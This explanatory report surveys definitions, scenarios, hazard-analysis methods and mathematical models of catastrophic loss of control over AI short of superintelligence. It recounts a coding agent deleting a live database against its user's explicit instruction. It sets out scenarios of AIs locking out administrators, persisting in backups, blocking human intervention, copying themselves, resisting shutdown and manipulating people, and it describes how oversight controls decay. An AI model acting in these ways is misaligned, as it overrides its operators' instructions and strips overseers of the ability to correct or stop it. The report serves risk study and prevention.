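# Catastrophic risk from losing control of powerful AI, short of superintelligence

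## What loss of control means and when it counts as a catastrophe

Loss of control is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing. The best-known form involves superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but control could also be lost without it. People could put a competent AI system in charge of something they depend on, and the system could mismanage it. By the time anyone understood what was happening, they could take back control only at enormous cost.

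Suppose the water utilities of a dry coastal region put an AI system in charge of their pumps and reservoirs, with the goal of meeting each day's demand as cheaply as possible. The system is about as capable as a good engineer, but it works faster and around the clock. It pumps groundwater, the cheapest source, and bills fall for two years. But nobody set a minimum level for the aquifer, and in the third summer seawater gets into the wells. The system has not had to outwit anybody, and the engineers can switch it off in a minute. But most of the people who knew how to run the network by hand have left, and the reservoirs, which the system kept low to save money, hold nine days' water for four million people. Hospitals close and people die in the heat. Restoring a supply takes months and many billions of dollars.

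The system in this story is an AI agent, which means it takes actions over many steps, with tools, to reach a goal. Such agents often run on general-purpose AI, models that can write, program, plan and answer questions without having been built for any one task. The agent is also misaligned, which means it tends to act against what its developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ordinary ways this happens. People may give a system a goal that is a poor stand-in for what they want (a proxy objective), as the daily cost of water was. Or the system may learn the wrong thing from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

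Misalignment alone is not enough to cause a loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a system must also have the capability to undermine human control and the propensity to use it (how readily it does so when it can), and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the setting is, on the system's affordances (its means of affecting the world) and on its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with them). In the aquifer example, the utilities created nearly all of this opportunity themselves. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, add in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a system with perfectly good goals can still malfunction, so solving misalignment would leave some danger for as long as the opportunity remained.

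### Four definitions and a deleted database

The *International AI Safety Report* sets a high bar for loss of control. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a case counts if recovery is possible but ruinously hard. Such cases do count under the 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) has since based an incident response framework on the same wording. "Extremely costly" is the part of the definition that matters for catastrophes short of superintelligence, but the report gives no figure for it.

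The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, which guides developers of general-purpose models in meeting their legal duties, describes the risk much more broadly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes loss of control as a failure of oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It does not specify how hard recovery must be.

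The longest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control. They include behaving contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, altering safety constraints without authorisation and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The seventh is a catch-all for other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity.

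These definitions differ on whether they cover a 2025 incident in which a coding agent wiped an entire live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. The European wording, read literally, covers it because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The Senate bill also covers it because the agent acted against an instruction, and the bill's words about harm to humanity most naturally apply only to the final catch-all. The *International AI Safety Report* wording does not cover it because, as Stix and colleagues note, regaining control was simple. RAND's definition is harder to apply because oversight did fail, but the loss was catastrophic only for the database's owner.

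Stix and colleagues doubt that the European drafters meant to catch cases like this. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading of the Code seems right. The Senate definition has no such requirement, so someone using it could find loss of control every week in the same incidents where someone using the 2026 wording might find none.

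Later lawmakers have tended to use the term without defining it. New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), treats loss of control of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations) as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A federal bill from July 2026, the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops that condition. Neither text defines loss of control. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary by a self-declared non-lawyer, interprets the federal wording as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That would be a much lower bar than "extremely costly or impossible". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

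Older industries offer little help in defining loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, while in the nuclear industry it can mean anything from a runaway chain reaction to a missing radioactive source. The disagreement has practical consequences. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Nearly a year later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) still listed loss of control among the risks that lack agreed evaluation methods.

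### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by disabling a monitor, copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over so much to AI systems that they can no longer direct what happens, even if no system resists. The water example is passive throughout, and the engineers always have the off switch. It still counts as loss of control under the 2026 wording, because control requires being able to notice, decide and intervene in time, and by the third summer intervening would cause deaths.

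Most work on defining loss of control concerns the active kind. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to this kind and discuss over-reliance on AI under human autonomy. Stix and colleagues leave gradual human disempowerment out of their review because its nature is uncertain. This focus is understandable. Active loss of control is easier to test, since an experimenter can give a model a shutdown command and watch what it does. Passive loss of control may have no comparable moment to observe. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. They expect it to arrive gradually as models gain influence over economic and social decisions. Apollo's researchers also describe a "creeping problem" in which it is hard to tell when control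 is lost, especially in advance.

### Where catastrophe begins

Loss of control and catastrophe can occur separately, but the worry is about cases where they occur together. A model that copied itself onto rented servers and did nothing else would be out of control but might harm nobody. If an agent helped release a dangerous virus and its operators switched it off an hour later, there would be a catastrophe without any lasting loss of control over the agent.

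In this report, a catastrophe is harm on a national or global scale, such as mass deaths or damage of a billion dollars or more, from which recovery is possible. Afterward, there are still people to rebuild and change the rules. An existential catastrophe is much larger in scale and can't be recovered from, because it means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Legislation has set numerical minimums for a catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft that the California State Assembly analysed set the casualty threshold at 100 people. New York adopted the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, effective January 2027, and the FRONTIER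 Act also uses them.

Fifty people is a low threshold for a catastrophe, since a single airliner crash can kill more than that. The definition is otherwise narrow. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The water system did none of these things, so it would probably fall outside the statute however many people died. Slow harm may also not count as a "single incident", and costs such as medical treatment or lost working time are not clearly damage to property.

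Emergency planners set the threshold differently. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment that defined how large the losses from a hazard must be to count as a national-level event. The figure was $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adopt this highest figure, about $1.4 billion after inflation, as their lower boundary. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) instead uses deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. The paper is about China, whose national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. US law sets a higher threshold for global catastrophic risk, which it describes as the risk of events that significantly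 harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and collected the scenarios in them to find out what researchers have in mind when they write about loss of control. A passage counted as a scenario if it described in detail how an outcome came about, or argued for it step by step. It counted as loss of control if it fitted any of four definitions, including those in the European Code and the Senate bill. Forty scenarios met both criteria. The team then kept the twelve whose outcome was specific enough to estimate its cost, either by matching it to an existing estimate or by a rough calculation.

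| Outcome in the scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | Sum implied in the story |
| An email assistant makes a population anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more US adults had an anxiety disorder |
| Grid-management AIs cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Value of the electricity that US and EU users would lack |
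| Military AIs set off a regional conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan |
| A security AI locks administrators out of infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Losses from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria at national scale |
| Terrorist groups release AI-assisted bioweapons | $14.4 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 |
| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | $16.7 trillion | First three years of the Great Depression |
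| A pandemic kills 25 to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | $50,000 per life |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of a published estimate and total world wealth |

From these they built a scale with three bands. *Deviation* covers events below the $1.4 billion threshold that people can contain easily, such as the deleted database. *Bounded* loss of control runs from that threshold up to existential catastrophe. It does great damage and is hard to contain, but it can be contained. *Strict* loss of control is maximal and permanent, with extinction as the standard case. Eight of the twelve scenarios are bounded and the other four are strict.

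To plot the scenarios, the team converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

A tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and extinction scores almost 100. A footnote gives the scenarios' range as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but the two lowest estimates in the appendix are $3 billion and $6.3 billion.

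Stix and colleagues infer from the empty bottom band that loss of control, as researchers use the term, does not include today's mishaps. The inference has some support, because the Senate definition, one of their filters, would have let small incidents through. But people seldom write scenarios about small incidents, and 28 of the 40 scenarios were dropped because nobody could estimate their cost. Two of the remaining scenarios are also close to the bottom band. The estimate for the email scenario assumes that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point. If they rose by 0.2 points, the cost would be about $1.3 billion a year, and the scenario would count as a deviation.

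A deeper limitation is that the graph uses cost to measure both severity and persistence. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly, while persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system and interrupt the harm already under way. The scenarios contained too little information about persistence to price it separately, so the team used the same dollar figure for both. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot separate a terrible but brief disaster from a milder one that is nearly impossible to stop, although the 2026 definition depends on that distinction. The team acknowledges that cost may not be the perfect proxy and that severity and persistence need not be equal.

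The bounded band is also extremely wide. It includes both a $3 billion theft and the deaths of at least two billion people, a 40,000-fold range in cost. The authors expect further research to divide it. They deliberately did not estimate how likely any scenario is.

### Short of superintelligence

Some researchers reserve the term loss of control for AI that has become more intelligent than people. Others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, require only a "sufficiently capable machine". The definition affects which scenario one has to find plausible. In a superintelligent takeover, an AI defeats any resistance humanity can organise, and the result is permanent. In most scenarios short of superintelligence, people do regain control, and the catastrophe is the damage done before then and by the effort to regain it.

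In the scenario with the locked-out administrators, for example, a security AI that is by then embedded across government, banking and hospitals flags human delay as a risk and revokes the administrators' access. People eventually take the systems offline, but copies persist in firmware and backups, and recovery is slow. The AI needs deep technical skill for this, but its main advantage is the access the administrators gave it. A catastrophe's severity does not always match the AI's intelligence, though. The pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity or more counts as bounded, even though the attacker in its source scenario is superintelligent.

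Two routes to catastrophe recur in these scenarios. One involves resources that people depend on, often common-pool resources, which are limited stocks that many people use and from which it is hard to exclude anyone, such as a fishery, an aquifer or a shared energy reserve. In the blackout scenario, US utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The systems use blackouts to balance supply and demand. Consumers respond by buying batteries, which raises demand, and the systems restrict battery production. Eventually some of them block human intervention, and passive loss of control becomes active. Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU goes unmet for three months. At the low end, users go without 82 million megawatt-hours, worth $10,000 each to them, for a total of about $0.8 trillion.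 At the high end, the shortfall is 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each, or $3.7 trillion.

One warning sign that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which an AI system obtains restricted software access, higher permissions or human helpers. This does not cover a system that exhausts a shared resource, such as water or power, while staying within its permissions, as the water system did.

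In the other route, an AI system causes harm through human decisions, by steering people towards destructive acts. In one of the bioweapon scenarios, an escaped AI contacts terrorist groups, manipulates them and helps them build the weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list manipulation, including the targeting of vulnerable users, among their warning signs. The email assistant is a less obvious example, in which no one intends any harm. Over several years, people grow anxious about writing to one another and quick to take offence, and many come to distrust others. The assistant never breaks a rule or resists a command. Its makers measured how much people used it, and later regret not asking users how they felt about their email.

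## Theories of how control fails, from engineering and accident analysis

Most definitions of loss of control leave control itself undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome can't be inevitable, so someone whose goal is for the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. The paper's account draws on cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves.

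On this account, someone can have control with respect to one goal but not another. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s) that returns "yes" if system s can reliably achieve goal g. In the aquifer example, the function might return "yes" for the dry region's goal of getting cheap water this year, but "no" for its goal of having any water in three years. Whether people have lost control therefore depends on which people are meant and what they are trying to do.

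### What control requires

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. People must be able to set and reset goals, they must have a working control loop, their system must have enough capacity to handle whatever disturbs it, and its parts must not work against the whole.

Goals have to change when circumstances do. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road misses the flight and loses the holiday. AI can make goals harder to change, for instance when an organisation has spent so much on a system built around one objective that it is reluctant to replace it. AI can also lead people to change their goals for the worse. Suppose a repairable fault makes a government's AI border surveillance unreliable, and the government sends troops to cover the gap. The neighbouring country could mistake this for an attack, which could lead to war.

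The control loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and it can break at any point. A bus company that measures demand through its app will miss older passengers who don't use it, and may cut their routes. The results of one decision can feed back into the next, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise builds to a howl. An intervention can be right but late, like antibiotics given after an infection has spread. AI now does some of the sensing, deciding and intervening in many places, and a self-driving car runs the entire loop. Chin and colleagues cite wrongful arrests that followed errors in live facial recognition as an example of AI causing a failure of sensing.

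The capacity requirement comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it the law of requisite variety in 1956. Variety means the number of different disturbances that can arise, or the number of different responses a regulator has. If a regulator faces D disturbances with R responses, and no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, it can't keep the number of different outcomes below D ÷ R. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes remain, and holding the system to a single outcome would take 12 responses.

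In practice, speed and volume matter as much as the number of options. A defence system that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. A system can also do less than it is capable of. For example, a powerful heater set to save fuel may leave the room cold in a blizzard.

AI can reduce the variety of responses available to people. In one randomised trial that Chin and colleagues describe, people worked on fractions with an AI assistant until researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Organisations can lose capacity too. The payments company Klarna slowed its hiring after its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, but service on unusual cases got worse and Klarna had to start hiring again. AI can also give people more to deal with, as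 when courts have to check large amounts of evidence that has become easy to fake.

Finally, the parts of a system need roughly compatible goals. Two booksellers on Amazon once used pricing programs that each followed their own rule and kept reacting to each other, until a book was priced at more than $23 million and nobody could sell it. An AI system with a proxy objective can become misaligned with the organisation around it in a similar way. But strict alignment reduces variety, the range of ways the parts can respond. A delivery driver who can choose the route can get around a closed road, but can also steal the parcels. The same trade-off applies to an AI agent's permissions, because a tightly restricted agent is safer but copes less well with surprises.

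### Losing control when no AI gains it

If control means being able to reach one's own goals, an AI can destroy people's control without gaining any itself. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone is enough to cause this loss. In the aquifer example, the region lost control of its water even though the pumping system never had more power than the utilities had given it. In the fake evidence example, the AI tools may even do exactly what their users ask, and judges still lose the ability to tell what happened.

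This conclusion depends on a very loose definition of losing control. Chin and colleagues accept that people lose some control whenever they miss a train. Under the 2026 wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, the courts' trouble would not count as loss of control, because users still control the AI systems. The broader view is still useful for studying passive loss of control, where monitoring the AI for disobedience would reveal nothing, so someone has to monitor the aquifer.

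### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% in minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. The programs behind this "flash crash" were simple by today's standards, and none was designed to take control of anything. Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash for almost five months. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary of their findings.

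At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. These contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. This program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

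Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and began selling them on at 2:41. Over the next four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000. The program sold faster as volume rose, because its 9% rule added 90 contracts to its target for every 1,000 that traders passed back and forth. In one stretch of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on balance. By then, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

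People had little chance to intervene at the end. In testimony for CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, Duffy (2010) said the final plunge was 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. But the fund's staff had 13 minutes before that to stop their program, and they let it run.

In the stock market, people did step in, and some prices got worse. Many firms' trading systems were preset to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether some disaster had occurred that they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew. Others traded by hand but lacked the requisite variety to keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent, while others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

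The exchange's automatic safeguard ended the fall in the futures market by pausing E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Control returned without anyone switching off the fund's program, which kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

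CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on the fund, noting that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. The second figure is weak evidence, because 9% was the program's target. CFTC (2015) later gave a better reason for doubt, accusing a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and his company of putting close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price for over two hours before the crash, using large orders they meant to cancel. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records his admission that he contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, which means that some of the information other traders received was false.

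Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, so the crash was neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control in the strict sense. It was also unusually easy to stop, because a market can close for five seconds with almost no harm, unlike a power grid or a hospital's oxygen supply.

### Looking for hazards in advance

Older methods of accident analysis look for the part that broke. They would be hard to apply to the flash crash, in which the fund's program and the traders' computers mostly did what their owners set them up to do. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, and an accident as a failure of the controls meant to keep it there.

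STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this idea before an accident happens. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to what and what information comes back. Next they look for commands that would be unsafe, because someone gives them when they shouldn't, fails to give them, gives them at the wrong time or keeps them up for too long or too short a time. In the last step they ask what could cause each one, or stop a safe command from working. The causes fall into four classes, which the aquifer example can illustrate:

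| Where the fault lies | How it could drain the aquifer |
|---|---|
| Controller | The AI system has no rule about a minimum water level |
| Sensor | Readings of salt in the wells arrive weeks late |
| Actuator | The system orders a pump to stop, but the switch fails |
| Controlled process | A drought stops the aquifer refilling, so normal pumping empties it |

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, turned these classes into prompts for people who run systems containing AI. They tried the prompts on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They note that an AI can be both a controller and something people are trying to control, and that a hazard can arise even when every AI works exactly as its training intended. So far the prompts cover only a simple arrangement with one controller,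 which would exclude the flash crash. The paper leaves systems of many AI agents, and systems that no single controller runs, to later work.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human review and restricted access. Using STPA, they identified the hazard that staff might shut down an agent only after it had done damage. Staff might spot the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. Such a delay is realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe checking agents' work after a session has ended, when the new code may already be in use.

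The team found other weaknesses using two related methods. First, it read companies' published safety frameworks as if they were engineering designs, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who could cut it back, though such a person may exist inside the companies. Second, it looked at how ordinary work could wear down good controls as staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. These changes weaken several safeguards at once, so the safeguards can no longer back one another up. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check only whether the code fits the explanation.

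These results are possible hazards. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, without observing a company at work. Their analysis of everyday drift also assumes that nobody, including the AI, is trying to get around the controls.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that people could always fix the flaws that hazard analysis finds. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event sets off the next with little slack in between.

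Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. Engineers had added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure, but in 1966 it came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on management, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires central command and drilled responses.

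Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but during flight operations even junior crew can halt a landing if they see a hazard. This suggests an organisation can combine discipline with local judgement, at least if it trains constantly and encourages people to report their own mistakes.

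The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's. Although the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation seemed to favour the optimists, Sagan found a series of alarming near misses, some of them caused partly by safety measures. The dispute is hard to settle with accident records because Perrow held that accidents in such systems were inevitable, but not necessarily frequent. Decades without a disaster are therefore compatible with both views.

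AI companies probably have a harder job than a carrier crew. The crew can practise for years with aircraft that behave in much the same way, whereas a company may replace its model overnight and be left with monitors tuned to the old one. Coupling is also a concern, because many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of businesses' paid API access to language models in 2025. A single fault could therefore affect many organisations at once, including ones that are each other's backup.

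### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of losing control that might involve no accident to warn people that something is wrong. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on.

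The argument then supposes that AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in these roles. Organisations that keep humans in them fall behind competitors that don't, so the replacement continues even if few people want the overall result. People lose the bargaining power that came from being needed, and threats to strike or emigrate no longer work. Changes in one area speed up changes in others. For example, companies that have grown rich on AI can press governments for looser rules, and AI-made media can make the new arrangements seem normal. In the end, even if no AI disobeys anyone, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in words that Chin and colleagues quote.

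Kulveit and colleagues think this outcome could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. But lesser catastrophes could happen much earlier, once people depend on systems they can no longer control.

One objection is that people don't have to be useful to have power. Pensioners and shareholders have influence through votes and property. If AI systems were loyal to their users, people could also have them invest, argue and campaign on their behalf. This objection depends on rights lasting when the people who hold them have nothing to withhold. Pensioners are weak evidence for this, because they live among working people who expect to be pensioners one day. States funded by oil are a closer comparison. Many political scientists think that rulers who don't need taxes are less answerable to their citizens. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it had strong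 democratic institutions before it found the oil, so the timing of safeguards may matter a great deal.

Other critics say that humanity never had the control it is supposedly losing. Chin and colleagues discuss the related view that people can disturb a society from outside but cannot command it. They reply that shaping the conditions under which others act is also a form of control. Humanity has occasionally exercised this kind of control on a global scale. For example, it detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer is slowly recovering.

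### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues also expect competition to raise the risk, but in their account a specific trigger causes the failure. They expect AI to become more capable, and economic and strategic pressure to put it in more critical places with wider permissions. They argue that unless people manage this carefully, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause loss of control. Either misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger that loss. Because it is hard to guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction, they conclude that society would almost certainly face a threat of loss of control eventually.

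The argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious trigger is 1% a year. The chance of at least one in a century is then 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty over longer periods. But if engineers learned enough from small failures to halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total chance would never pass about 18%. Commercial aviation has followed something like the second path, since aircraft still malfunction but fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously. Airlines learned partly from crashes, though, and national-scale failures would do too much harm for society to learn about them in the same way.

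A malfunction also has to be of a particular kind to cause a catastrophe. Many faults make a system stop or produce obvious nonsense. A dangerous fault would have to keep the system running in a harmful way that people could stop only with heavy losses, or else strike a system that people can't do without. The argument therefore seems strongest for passive loss of control. If the aquifer region had kept 90 days' water in its reservoirs instead of nine, the same fault would have been expensive but not catastrophic. Stix and colleagues accept that preparation matters, and they propose keeping a state of vulnerability permanently "suspended" through limits on AI systems, monitoring and emergency plans.

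None of these theories provides a probability, and Carlucci and colleagues explain why estimating one would be difficult. Analysts of cyberattacks can divide an attack into standard steps, use decades of records to estimate the chance of each step, and combine the results. Loss of control has no established list of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how readily models misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers. Theory can show that a route to catastrophe is possible and where someone could block it, but ordinary precautions may nearly always block a route that looks alarming in a diagram. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank the hazards they found, because that would require incident histories and figures on monitoring and code review that AI companies have not published.

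## Mathematical models of systems that pursue an incomplete goal

In the aquifer example, the pumping system ran the reservoirs low because its goal did not include keeping them full. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out how general this failure is. They study systems whose proxy objective includes only some of the things people value, and look for the conditions under which such a system uses up the rest.

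### A worked example

Suppose a society has 100 units of a resource, which it can use for output now (a) or hold as a reserve (b). People value both, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The natural logarithm, ln, behaves this way, so let

true value = ln a + ln b, where a + b = 100

The society starts with 20 units of output and 80 in reserve. It then puts an AI system in charge and rewards the system only for *a*.

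| Output a (the reward) | Reserve b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

For the first 30 units, the reward and the true value rise together, so anyone judging the system by its early results would think it was working. Over the next 30 units, the true value falls back to where it started, even though the reward has reached four times its starting level. The last step in the table covers less than one unit but reduces the true value by almost as much as the 79 units before it.

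Once the society is using all 100 units, more output can come only from the reserve, so the system draws on it even though reducing the reserve is not one of its goals.

### The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result. Their model has L attributes that people care about, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>L</sub>, each with a minimum level. Raising any attribute increases true value, U(s), but also tightens a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. The system changes the world step by step until it maximizes a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L).

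If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its highest point.

Driving a missing attribute to its minimum may not matter if that minimum is tolerable. The main theorem therefore requires that, for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u be compact. This roughly means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. If the condition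 fails, there is no such guarantee.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, along with some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resource put into it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (∂C/∂s<sub>i</sub>)

The sensitivity has to fall towards zero as the attribute grows. In the worked example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b, which start at 0.05 and 0.0125, so moving a unit from reserve into output is worthwhile. They are equal at (50, 50), and by (99, 1) a unit of reserve is worth 99 times as much as a unit of output.

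The paper also models a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The designers can include only two of them in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything its goal omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the worked example, this would be safe but useless, because output would stay at 20 if the reserve were held at 80. The remedy helps only where the system can improve the proxy without changing what the goal omits. It also requires the system to avoid side effects on a large and partly unknown set of things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

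The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. People include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the system run for a while, and then choose again. In the example, they would reward output only until it reaches 50. This works only if the system wastes nothing, since a wasteful one could destroy a large reserve for a tiny gain in output. The system must also act slowly relative to how often people check it. If it moves one unit a day, people reviewing it monthly would catch it at (50, 50). At five units a day, it empties the reserve in 16 days. Finally, the system must not interfere with people's ability to change its goal.

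Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If people always include the most and least sensitive attributes and the system leaves everything else alone, the world converges on the best possible state.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, even though they use a proxy mainly because these are hard to measure. Neth prefers the looser rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. People would then need to know only the direction of change, though even that can be hard to tell when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

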